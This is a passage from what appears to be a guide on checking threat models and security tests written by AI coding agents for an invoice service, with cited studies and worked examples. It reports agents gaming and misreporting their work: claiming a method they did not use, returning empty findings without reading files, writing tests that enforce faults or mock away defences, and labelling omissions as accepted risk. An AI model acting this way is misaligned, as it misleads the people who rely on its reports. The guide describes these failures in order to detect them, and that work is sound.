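The program prints 46 sentences from the agent's diagram, and it would be hard to call any of them false. A language model can produce the same content in more varied wording, which makes it harder to notice that the sentences are uninformative. The firm's rule that each threat must state an attacker, a precondition, an action and a consequence doesn't prevent this, because almost any entry could fill the four fields with "a malicious actor", "network access", "modifies the data" and "loss of integrity".

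Two questions expose most of this filler. Would the entry read the same for another system? And what observation would refute it?

| Entry | Same for another system? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could modify data in transit. | Yes | Nothing |
| A sufficiently motivated attacker could take over the PDF worker. | Yes, apart from the name | Nothing, since anyone can blame a failed attack on a lack of motivation |
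| A customer changes the invoice number in a request, and the API returns another company's invoice. | The threat is common, but the request belongs to this service | Requesting another company's invoice and getting a refusal |
| Denial of service against the file store: no serious threat, because the PDF worker can recreate every PDF from the database. | No | Deleting a PDF and finding that the service can't recreate it |

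The last entry explains why its cell has no serious threat. The firm should apply the same questions to such entries, because an agent can generate "not applicable" as easily as "an attacker could tamper with the file store".

A script can detect some boilerplate by removing the element names and comparing what remains. The eight tampering entries for the program's data flows would then be identical. The script would miss the repetition if the agent paraphrased the sentence each time, so a person should also read a few entries chosen at random. If half of the 46 entries were boilerplate, a random sample of five would include none of them about 2.5% of the time.

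### Herley's argument

The question about refutation comes from a wider argument about security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no possible evidence could count against much of the advice security experts give. The reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. A system is secure if bad outcomes will not happen to it, with no end date.
2. People can observe a bad outcome when it happens, but no observation establishes that one never will. Nobody can therefore observe that a system is secure.
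3. To call a defence necessary is to claim that every system without it is insecure.
4. To refute that claim, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks the defence. By step 2, nobody can observe one.
5. So no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary.

Herley mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the advice to use longer passwords, because a theft may still happen, just as a lack of lifeboats makes no difference to a ship's passengers until the ship sinks. The weaker claim that longer passwords improve security can't be tested either unless someone states what improvement they expect to observe.

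A mathematical proof can't show that a defence is necessary either, because it has to start from an assumption about what attackers can do, and no observation can show that the assumption is too pessimistic. Herley concludes that new information can justify adding a defence but never removing one, so useless measures accumulate and nobody can rank them.

The claim that the list is complete is about what is sufficient rather than what is necessary. It means that no bad outcome will follow if the service deals with everything on the list. Herley points out that a single successful attack refutes a claim of sufficiency. He also notes that security goals based on threat modeling fail when an attacker does something the model didn't include.

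A list of threats is complete if it includes every threat that matters. A reviewer can refute a claim of completeness by finding one such threat that is missing from the list, but to confirm the claim, the reviewer would need to know all the threats that matter.

However, Herley's argument does apply to individual entries. A reviewer who wants to delete "an attacker could modify data in transit" will find no evidence that the entry is unnecessary. The list can therefore only grow, and the agent's filler stays in it. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference, as an entry about a specific forged notice does.

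A claim that the list is complete is also harder to refute in practice than in theory. An agent, or the company that sells it, can argue that a missed threat doesn't matter. The owner can prevent this by deciding in advance what matters, such as any way for someone to read an invoice that the owner's rules bar them from seeing. The firm may also first learn of a missed threat from a break-in, so it needs ways to look for missing threats earlier.

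Narrower claims avoid the problem because someone can check every case. "Every address at which the API accepts requests has an access rule" is a claim about a finite list at a given commit, so a script can confirm or refute it. A time limit also helps, since Herley's argument covers only predictions without one. After a year, the firm can check whether any customer reported access by a stranger, though it won't learn about cases nobody noticed.

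The threat model's assumptions also help in judging whether the list is complete. According to Herley, an assumption about what attackers *cannot* do can be refuted, because a successful attack will show that it is false. Assumption A1, that only the firm and the provider have the signing secret, is an example. A list that depends on A1 is complete only as long as A1 holds, and the firm can ask the provider now whether it does.

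### Planted flaws

The firm can measure how much an agent overlooks by creating threats itself. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace this idea in software to Mills of IBM, who proposed in 1972 that developers plant artificial defects before testing. The share of planted defects that testers find is an estimate of the share of real ones they find.

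Suppose a specialist plants ten flaws in a copy of the invoice service, and the agent's threat model includes eight of them along with 12 real threats. If the agent is as good at finding real threats as planted ones, the 12 are 80% of the real threats, so there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total and the threat model is missing three.

The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa, a specialist in software reliability, that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The estimate of three missing threats is therefore probably too low. A poor result is more informative than a good one, because an agent that misses obvious planted flaws has very likely missed subtler real ones.

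Planting flaws to check a threat model also takes more thought than planting bugs for a tester to find. A threat exists whether or not the code defends against it, so deleting the signature check doesn't change which threats belong on the list. The specialist has to add a feature that creates a new threat, such as a URL where anyone can export all invoices, or a nightly job that emails PDFs to an address the customer typed. The agent must not have access to the copy's history, where the additions would be easy to spot.

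Models also tend to miss a larger share of the flaws when a file contains many. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with one, three, five or nine known vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one, but 39% in C files with nine. It made almost no false reports, so it seems to have stopped too early. The same pattern appeared in nearly every programming language tested, and the models typically found three or four of nine vulnerabilities.

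Today's coding agents are much stronger than these models, so the drop may be smaller for them. The firm would still do better to plant two or three flaws in each of several copies than ten in one file.

### Past incidents and catalogues

Building a test from real flaws that someone has already found and fixed avoids the suspicion that the test is too easy. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes such a test, built at Airbnb from outside researchers' reports, professional penetration tests and the company's own engineers' findings. Each flaw had to exist in the code just before its fix and be gone just after, which provided a dated copy of the code with a known flaw.

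The test had two versions. In one, an agent reviewed the change that had introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the repository as it stood before the fix, starting from a given set of files. The agent was not told what the flaw was or whether there was one. A second language model then judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially mitigated the flaw.

| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change (40 cases) | Flaws found when searching the repository (49 cases) |
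|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The numbers come from single runs at one company, and their margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 71.4% is about 58% to 82%. The judge was GPT-5.5, which may have favoured its own findings. The agents were also looking for vulnerabilities rather than writing threat models. Even so, the best agent missed more than a quarter of the known flaws, although it had a set of files to start from.

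Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also read each agent's logs and found that in 12 of the 40 reviews of a change, Opus returned an empty list of findings without opening any files. An empty list is evidence that there is nothing to find only if the agent read the relevant code, and even then the evidence is weak. The firm should therefore keep the agent's log and use it to check that the agent opened the files for any cell marked "no threat".

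A small firm can run a smaller version of this test by taking each security bug it has fixed, giving an agent the code from just before the fix, and asking for a threat model. A new service has no past bugs to use, so the firm would have to use incidents from similar services, and the model may have been trained on the famous ones. Past incidents also include only what people found and reported. At Airbnb, missing authorization was so common among the past incidents that the researchers had to adjust their sample.

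Catalogues draw on many organisations' experience. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared three published methods for modeling threats to systems that contain AI. They applied each method to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of a language model. They then compared the resulting threats with a catalogue, OWASP's list of ten risks for applications of this kind, nine of which were relevant.

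One method covered three of the nine risks, and the other two covered the same four. None produced a threat for the remaining five, which included weaknesses in software from suppliers and language models with too much freedom to act. Using all three methods would have covered no more risks than using either of the better two alone. The study covers one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which risks, but it gives reason to doubt that agreement between methods is a sign that little is missing.

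### Estimating what is missing from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many of a later catch have marks. If most of the later catch is marked, the population is probably small. Software inspection researchers borrowed this method, called capture–recapture, and treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

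The firm could apply it to threats. Suppose the coding agent lists 18 threats and a second agent, which has not seen that list, finds 15. Nine are on both lists. The coding agent therefore found nine of the second agent's 15, or 60%. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the threats, the coding agent's 18 should also be 60% of the total, so the total is 18/0.6 = 30. In general, with n₁ threats on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimate is

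N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

| Threats on both lists | Estimated total | Different threats seen | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 × 15/9 = 30 | 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 | 6 |
| 13 | 18 × 15/13 ≈ 21 | 18 + 15 − 13 = 20 | About 1 |

Before using the formula, someone has to remove the boilerplate and the wrong entries. If two agents both fill all 46 cells with generic sentences, they share all 46 entries, and the formula gives 46 × 46/46 = 46, so no threats appear to be missing. Wrong entries that appear on only one list raise the estimate. If each agent invented three of its unshared threats, removing them leaves lists of 15 and 12 entries with nine shared, and the estimate falls from 30 to 20.

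The formula also assumes that every threat is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the service has 40 threats, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. The coding agent lists 17 of the obvious ones and one obscure one, and the second agent lists 15 obvious ones. If they choose independently among the obvious threats, they will share about 17 × 15/20, or 13. The lists again have 18 and 15 entries with 13 shared, so the estimate is again about 21, which is close to the number of obvious threats and leaves out nearly all the obscure ones.

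Experiments with people found the same bias. Briand and colleagues used inspections by software professionals at NASA to estimate how many defects each requirements document contained, then compared the estimates with the known number. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or five, a version that allows for some defects being easier to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the estimates are too low because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions.

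So two lists are too few for a reliable number, but comparing them can still show that threats are missing. If the lists share only nine of 24 valid threats, each agent clearly overlooked several that the other found, and both probably missed others. A script should do the arithmetic, because an agent may claim to have done it when it hasn't. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was told to use capture–recapture to estimate the number of documents in a collection. The agent named the method in its answer but had instead scaled up from a small sample.

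### When two language models agree

Thirteen shared threats out of 20 would be reassuring if the two agents had worked independently. But agents with the same training may overlook the same threats, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate of how many threats both missed, even though neither list is more complete.

A model from another company is less of a safeguard than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies,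 so a firm that pays for two of the best models may get less variety than it expects.

Different models also tend to make similar errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models in forecasting 568 events. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

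These tasks are quite different from finding threats. Closer evidence comes from *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), in which several models assigned STRIDE categories to threats against mobile networks. For an attacker who eavesdrops on a connection, the reference answer included information disclosure, spoofing and tampering, but almost all the models' answers included only the first of these three. The models left out the same categories even though they only had to classify a threat they were given. At Airbnb, where the agents had to search for flaws, all three models consistently missed four classes of flaw, including errors in business logic.

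Agreement among agents doesn't prove that a listed threat is real. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case where more than 80 agents, including some instructed to find fault, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

The evidence is mixed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models give nearly identical answers to open-ended requests. Some of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same request, and different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. But the similarity didn't disappear. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, about 80% of the responses compared it to a river.

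A second model can improve the list of threats even if the overlap between models is useless for estimating what is missing. In three of Airbnb's cases, GPT-5.5 read the file with a dangerous function call and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably recognised that kind of call. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A firm collecting threats doesn't need a vote, because it can keep every threat that any agent proposes and check each one.

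The firm can make the lists more independent by giving the agents different starting points. One could work through the diagram, and another could look for ways to break each of the owner's rules. A list from a human specialist is even more useful. Suppose the two agents list 20 threats between them, and a specialist lists ten, only five of which are among the 20. The formula now gives a total of 20 × 10/5 = 40 threats. The exact number is unreliable, but the firm would know that the agents' agreement had made their lists look more complete than they were.

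### The people who leave

All of these methods would probably miss one threat that the invoice service's list omits. Several people at each of the firm's business customers have their own logins. The owner needs anyone who leaves a customer company to lose access to its invoices within a day, but nobody told the agent. It wrote a service in which a login works until the firm's staff delete it, which they do only when somebody asks.

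A bookkeeper who leaves a customer to work for a competitor can therefore keep reading her old employer's invoices for months, without guessing a password or changing a number in a request. The API confirms her identity and checks that her login belongs to the company whose invoice she wants, then returns the invoice as the agent intended.

Comparing the diagram with the code reveals nothing, because her requests follow the declared flow from the browser to the API. The cells for that flow and for the API can all contain specific, correct threats. Planted flaws don't help, because the specialist who plants them doesn't know the rule either. Two agents given the same code and instructions both lack the rule, so their lists can agree completely.

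A good agent might still come close, because accounts left open after they are needed are a well-known problem. An agent with a catalogue of access-control weaknesses may well list "a former employee of a customer keeps access". It could then truthfully add, as a mitigation, that staff delete logins on request. Whether that is good enough depends on the owner's limit, which is one day here, though another firm might accept a yearly clean-up.

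The nearest evidence again comes from Airbnb. One of the four classes that every model missed was the exposure of data fields that only company staff should see. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri explain that the agents couldn't infer from the code's structure which fields those were. A rule about people who leave can't be inferred that way either, since it exists only in the owner's head or perhaps in a contract.

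The one-page model that the owner approves before coding could have exposed the gap, but only with the right question. If the page contains the rule "people at a customer company may read that company's invoices (inferred)", the owner will agree, because the rule is correct, even though it omits when the permission ends. For every access rule, the agent should therefore ask when the permission ends, how the service finds out, and how quickly it must act. The agent can ask these questions without knowing anything about the firm, and an owner with no knowledge of software can answer them.

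The owner can also go through events instead of data, such as someone joining a customer company, changing jobs within it or leaving, or the customer ceasing to do business with the firm. The staff member who answers customers' emails may know of cases that the owner has forgotten. They may still miss the next unstated rule, because somebody has to think of the event that involves it.

The written rule must also specify whether the day starts when the person leaves or when the customer reports the departure. The service can't know about a departure that nobody has reported, so the owner probably has to start the day at the report and give each customer a way to make one. A tester can then report a fictional leaver, wait a day, and check that the API refuses both a new login and any session that was still open. The threat model also now assumes that customers report departures promptly, which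 each customer can confirm or deny.

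## Testing the mitigations that the model claims

The invoice service's threat model lists the threat that customers will try to read each other's invoices, with one mitigation claim: "The API checks that an invoice belongs to the caller's company." The page that displays an invoice makes this check, but the route that downloads the PDF doesn't. (A route is an API address that accepts one kind of request, plus the code that answers it.) Somebody has to try the attack to find this fault. Comparing the diagram with the code doesn't expose it, because the PDF travels along a declared flow whether or not the route makes the check. Looking for missing threats doesn't help either, because this threat is already listed and marked as dealt with.

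### Stating what would count as failure

To test a claim, a tester needs to know who acts, what they do, what the defence protects, and what refusal to expect.

| Mitigation claim | Actor | Action | Protected thing | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The API checks that an invoice belongs to the caller's company | A logged-in user at company A | Requests a PDF by its invoice number | An invoice of company B | "Not found", and no PDF |
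| The API checks a signature on every payment notice | Someone without the signing secret | Posts a notice with a false signature | The status of an unpaid invoice | An error, and the invoice stays unpaid |
| The PDF worker fetches logos only from public addresses | A customer | Enters an internal address as the logo's location | Machines on the firm's network | No connection, and an invoice without a logo |

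*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a "verification contract", a list of falsifiable guarantees that a person approves before any code exists. The sample contract for a document service guarantees that no user's request returns another user's document, whether directly or through a list, a search or an export. It also records as an open question whether an administrator may read every document. The invoice firm has to answer the same question about its own staff on the short page that the owner approves, or a tester won't know which result is correct.

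The kind of refusal a test expects also matters. If the API answers "forbidden" for another company's invoice and "not found" for a number that doesn't exist, a stranger can work out which invoice numbers are in use. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026), which presents a tool for testing whether one account can read another's data, rates this problem as low severity. A service avoids it by answering "not found" in both cases.

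### What each kind of check establishes

| Check | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Request company B's invoice as a user of company A | The service refused this request at this commit | Other routes, other inputs, other settings |
| Static-analysis query | Find every route that reads an invoice without calling the ownership check | Whether a call to the check appears everywhere it should | Whether the check is correct |
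| Configuration check | Read the file store's settings and confirm that it is not public | The setting at that moment | Whether somebody changes it tomorrow |
| Proof | Show that no address accepted by the logo filter is internal | The property holds for every input | Whether the formal description matches the real code and libraries |

Ready-made static-analysis rules do badly on access control. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) ran two common scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on code containing 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. Neither scanner found any of the 30, although Semgrep reported 6,398 other findings. The firm can do better by writing its own query, because it knows its rule and which function should enforce it. Such a query covers all the routes at once, which no single test does.

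But finding a check with a query doesn't show that the check works. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a business-intelligence platform. Before deleting an access token, the platform's code calls a permission library to check whether the caller may delete it. The code passes the caller's own user number as the token's owner and never looks up the real owner. The library therefore approves every caller, and anyone who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it. When Yang and colleagues showed the code to a language model and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether the code restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

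A correct check can also fail because it runs too early. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a program that checks a web address against a list of permitted patterns before decoding it, so the address it uses may differ from the one it checked. A filter on logo addresses could fail in the same way.

Yang and colleagues' tool, FLINT, accepts a language model's list of the places where a route reads or changes stored data, but it doesn't accept the model's claims that checks protect those places. A separate program has to confirm each claimed check by tracing where each compared value comes from. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and corrected code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same language model alone flagged 46.7%. A person reviewing an agent's threat model can apply the same rule and treat every claimed defence as absent until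 independent evidence supports it.

Proofs are rarely worth the effort for a small firm. They suit short code with many possible inputs, such as the logo filter, where no set of tests could cover every address a customer might type.

### The two-company test

The relevant code looks like this.

```python
# api/invoices.py
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
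    invoice = db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None or invoice.company_id != current_user.company_id:
        abort(404)
    return invoice.as_json()

# api/downloads.py
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/pdf")
@login_required
def download_pdf(invoice_id):
    return file_store.read(f"{invoice_id}.pdf")
```

Both routes require a login, but only the first compares the invoice's company with the caller's. The agent's threat model cites `api/invoices.py` and a passing test to support the claim. Both references are accurate, so the entry satisfies the firm's requirement even though the claim is false for downloads.

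The test needs two customers.

1. Start a test copy of the whole service, including the PDF worker. Create companies A and B with one login each.
2. Create an invoice for each company and wait until both PDFs exist.
3. Log in as B's user and download B's invoice. This has to succeed.
4. Log in as A's user and download A's invoice. This has to succeed too.
5. Still as A's user, request the PDF of B's invoice.
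6. Request the PDF of an invoice number that doesn't exist.
7. Pass the route only if the last two requests both get the same "not found" reply and neither returns a PDF.

On the download route, step 5 returns company B's invoice, so the test fails. The fix is to load the invoice's record first and make the same comparison as in `show_invoice`.

Without steps 3 and 4, the test could pass by accident. If the worker hadn't finished B's PDF, or A's login had expired, the API would refuse the request in step 5 for a reason unrelated to ownership. Barach's tool likewise fetches each object as its owner before trying to read it from another account. Some services answer a forbidden request with a success code and a generic message, so the tool reports a leak only if the reply contains the identifier of the requested object. A PDF has no such field, so the firm's test treats any PDF in reply to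 step 5 as a failure.

### Removing a defence to test the test

The same test passes when the firm runs it on the route that displays an invoice, with the invoice's data in place of the PDF. That could mean that the check works or that the test can't detect a missing check. To find out which, the firm deletes the comparison of companies from `show_invoice` in a copy of the code and runs the test again. The test should now fail at step 5. If it still passes, the earlier pass was not evidence that the check works.

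In software testing, a mutant is a deliberately damaged version of a program, and a test "kills" the mutant if the test fails when run on it. Sion and April's sample contract requires the tests to kill every mutant of the authorization checks. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes Meta's system, which generated 9,095 mutants of Android code and then wrote 571 tests to catch faults that existing tests had missed. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests offered to them but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, which was the system's purpose.

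The crudest mutant deletes the check. Subtler mutants each break one of the four conditions that Yang and colleagues set out for an ownership check.

| Condition | Mutant | Does the two-company test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The check acts for the logged-in caller | It takes the caller's company from a field in the request | No, unless A's user puts B's number in that field |
| It concerns the requested object | It looks up the caller's own latest invoice and checks that one | Yes |
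| Its failure ends the request | It logs the mismatch and returns the invoice anyway | Yes |
| It is strong enough for the action | It lets anyone who may read an invoice cancel it | No, because A's user may not read B's invoice either |

So the two-company test misses two of the four mutants. To catch them, the firm needs a request in which company A's user claims to belong to company B, and another login at company A that is allowed to read invoices but not cancel them.

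*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who used the same precaution with software that AI agents wrote for her. She recreated specific failures and confirmed that the corresponding checks failed. The study also describes missing results, a problem that mutants don't reveal. One of the project's audits stopped running without reporting a failure, and a separate report's pass rate included only checks that had produced a result. The firm's script should therefore specify how many tests to expect and count a missing result as a failure.

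### Covering every route

The agent's own test missed the fault because it covered only the display page, not the download route. The claim is about the whole API, so the firm needs a list of all the routes and a test for each one that handles a customer's data.

| Route | What the test has to establish |
|---|---|
| `GET /invoices` | B's invoice is not in A's list |
| `GET /invoices/search` | A search by A's user for B's exact invoice number finds nothing |
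| `GET /invoices/{id}` | A's user gets "not found" for B's invoice |
| `GET /invoices/{id}/pdf` | A's user gets "not found" for B's PDF |
| `PUT /billing-address` | A's request changes only A's address, even if it contains B's company number |
| `POST /payment-notices` | No customer logs in here, so the test with a false signature applies |

The best source for this list is the web framework, since it needs a record of every route to answer requests, and most frameworks can print the full list. Barach's tool reads an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of an API. By default it looks for pairs such as `/applications` and `/applications/{app_id}`, so it would probably skip the download address, which has `/pdf` after the number. An operator can configure such routes by hand, but only if they know about them.

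Agents find more access-control flaws when they work from a list of routes than when they search freely. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes each. They gave an agent up to 200 turns per application to search freely. It used 59 on average, usually stopped because it considered itself finished, and found three of the 30 flaws. Their system, ABSENTIA, uses the same language model but first maps the routes and then assigns an agent to each one. Each agent infers what its route should guarantee and tries to describe a request that breaks the guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 flaws, although for two of them it also reported the flaw in the corrected code. Of the 11 it missed, three were in routes that the map had left out, so no agent read them.

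Once the firm has the list, the additional tests take little work, because the same seven steps apply to every route that accepts an invoice number. A script can reject any commit that adds a route with neither a test nor an exemption from the owner. But the list covers only requests that go through the API. If the file store is open to the internet, a stranger can fetch PDFs from it directly, and only a configuration check or a request from outside will reveal that.

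### Who writes the tests

Suppose the agent took "customers can download invoices" to mean that any logged-in customer may download any invoice. It would write the download route as above, describe it in the threat model as requiring a login, and add a test in which a logged-in user downloads a PDF. The code, threat model and test would be consistent, and the test would pass. An outsider can't tell from the code whether this access rule was intended, since the code is often the only specification of an application's access rules, as *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) points out.

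*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often generated tests repeat a fault. The researchers inserted faults into 145 past changes to three scientific software projects and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the tests that enforced a fault still did after many later changes to the code. In the invoice service, a test like this would fail as soon as somebody repaired the download route, and an agent told to make all tests pass might then undo the repair.

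These were small artificial faults in numerical and data-handling code, so the percentages may not carry over to access control. Test generators typically revise a test until it passes on the existing code, which assumes the code is correct, and that mechanism probably does carry over.

Even for ordinary features, an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared coding agents' final tests with hidden tests for the same tasks. When an agent's own tests passed, its code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% when its own tests failed. In 321 cases the agent's tests passed although the work was wrong, and the agent had first confirmed that its test failed on the starting code in only 23 of those cases.

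Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write exploit demonstrations for reported flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The model sometimes redefined the contract's own functions inside the demonstration and put the flaw there, so the demonstration succeeded whether or not the real contract was vulnerable. *SmartPoC* therefore uses a program to remove such redefinitions before anything runs. It also compares the contract's state before and after the attack, because a demonstration can run to the end without achieving anything.

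A test of a defence can go wrong in the same way. To test the signature check, an agent might replace `verify_notice` with a stand-in that rejects everything. The test would then pass even if the real function accepted every notice. Programmers call such stand-ins mocks and use them legitimately to isolate one part of a program, but *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are particularly likely to add them. The firm can detect the problem by emptying the real `verify_notice` and rerunning the test, which will still pass if it never calls that function. The firm can also require its security tests to send ordinary web requests to a running copy of the service, with no access to its functions.

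Having a separate agent write the tests helps with both problems. Sion and April propose that this agent write them from the specification and the public interface before it sees the code. The coding agent gets only the requests that broke a guarantee, so it can't tailor its code to the tests. In their experiment with three services and 46 planted faults, tests written by an agent with a fresh context found more faults than the coding agent's own tests, though the agent occasionally misread the specification and wrote an incorrect test. Using a language model from a different company did not increase the number of faults found. For the invoice service, the second agent needs the owner's access rules and the list of routes. The owner should review the expected refusals, which fit on one page.

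### Reproducing findings in a sandbox

Codex Security, the OpenAI product that drafts a threat model before scanning a repository, starts from a suspected flaw rather than a claimed mitigation and tries to trigger it. According to OpenAI, it runs the proposed commands or tests in an isolated container, may build the project there if that helps, and records the output and whether each attempt succeeded. OpenAI says the product can also try the attack on the running system if the customer has supplied a suitable environment.

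When the agent encounters a defence, it is supposed to work out what the code is trying to guarantee and then look for a counterexample. OpenAI says the agent can extract a small piece of code and test it with many varied inputs, or use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The strongest evidence is a complete working attack. *Security Validation* (2026), a copy of the product's validation instructions on skills.sh, also tells the agent to look for evidence against each finding, record what it couldn't establish, and test the original code where possible instead of a rewritten version. The last instruction guards against the failure that Chen and colleagues observed, although an agent may not always follow it.

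OpenAI reports that false positives fell by more than half during Codex Security's trial period, but doesn't give the rate before or after. Reducing false positives is also a different goal from confirming that a defence works. If Codex Security can't reproduce a flaw, it keeps the logs and leaves the finding marked as unvalidated, without declaring the code safe.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. A container with an empty database has no company B, so a request for B's invoice returns "not found" and the attack appears to fail. The PDF worker might not start, or the agent might run out of attempts before it has created the right logins. Chen and colleagues had experts review samples of the findings that their system had failed to confirm. On three sets of contracts, 70%, 90% and 97% of the sampled findings were harmless, so 30% of those from the first set were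 real flaws. Confirmation wasn't conclusive either, since only 75% to 80% of the confirmed findings in the same review were correct.

A reviewer should therefore ask what happened during a failed attempt. A result such as "A's user got 'not found' for an invoice that B's user had just downloaded" supports the mitigation claim for that route, but "Could not reproduce" doesn't, because the log may show that the service never started.

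### Sorting the claims

Many of the claims in a threat model cannot be tested on the firm's own copy of the code. Sorting the claims by how someone could check them keeps readers from treating a long list of passing tests as evidence for the untested claims.

| How to check it | Examples from the invoice service | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now | Each route refuses other companies' users; the API rejects forged payment notices | A test that passes, and fails when someone removes the defence |
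| Only in deployment | The database accepts no connections from the internet; the PDF worker can't reach internal machines | The live settings with a date, and an attempted connection |
| Depends on another party | The payment provider protects the signing secret; customers report people who leave | A written commitment and some evidence that the other party keeps it |
| Decision to accept a risk | The firm won't pay for protection against floods of requests | The signature of someone with the authority to accept the loss |

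One sentence can belong in several rows. "Invoices are private" depends on the ownership checks, the file store's live settings and how the hosting company's staff behave. The agent should split it into three claims, or else a passing test for the first will seem to cover the other two. Sion and April's sample report is a useful model. It marks a guarantee about repeated payments as violated and separately lists what nobody verified because the test environment didn't run several copies of the service at once. It gives no overall score, since there is no established way to combine such different kinds of evidence.

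For claims that depend on another party, the reviewer should begin with the contract or a written statement from a named person. For the signing secret, the payment provider should state who can read it, how the firm can replace it, and how soon it would report a theft. A large provider will probably refuse to answer individual questions and offer an independent auditor's report instead. The reviewer then has to read the exceptions that the auditor noted and check that the report covers a recent period and this service, because a certificate for the provider's offices is little evidence about the signing secret.

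A contract can make each customer responsible for reporting people who leave, but customers may still forget. The firm can check by sending every customer a list of its active logins twice a year and asking for corrections. If several customers find former employees on their lists, the assumption about prompt reporting is false, and the firm needs another defence, such as logins that expire unless the customer renews them.

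A person must decide whether to accept a risk. An agent can write "risk accepted" beside any defence that it found too difficult to build, which makes an omission look like a deliberate decision. The reviewer should reject the entry unless it names the person who decided, who should be the owner in the case of the invoice service. The entry should also include a plain description of what could happen, roughly what that would cost, what the alternative would have cost, and when the decision expires. The owner can make a decision based on "Anyone can make the service unavailable for a day at little cost, customers would pay late, and protection costs a monthly fee", but not on "Denial of service: accepted". The owner may still accept the risk, and should reconsider when the decision expires or when a customer starts to depend on the service every day.

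## How reliably reviewers detect a wrong threat model

Once the checks have run, the owner, a hired developer or a second language model has to decide whether the firm accepts the threat model. The quickest way is to read the document and judge whether it sounds right. Several experiments have measured how well people do this.

### Real and invented threats

In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment they designed to study what helps people tell real threats from false ones. They piloted it with 41 master's students. Each student read two scenarios, one about updating a code repository on GitHub and one about deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Each scenario came with five realistic threats and five that the researchers had made up.

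One invented threat was that an attacker without an account submits code to the GitHub repository. In their answer key, the researchers count it as false because GitHub's branch protection rules prevent such submissions, but this assumes that the repository's owner has turned the rules on.

All the students had four and a half hours of training. One group then judged the threats using only the scenario description. The other groups also had a data-flow diagram, advice from ChatGPT-3.5, or both.

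| Extra material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Invented threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

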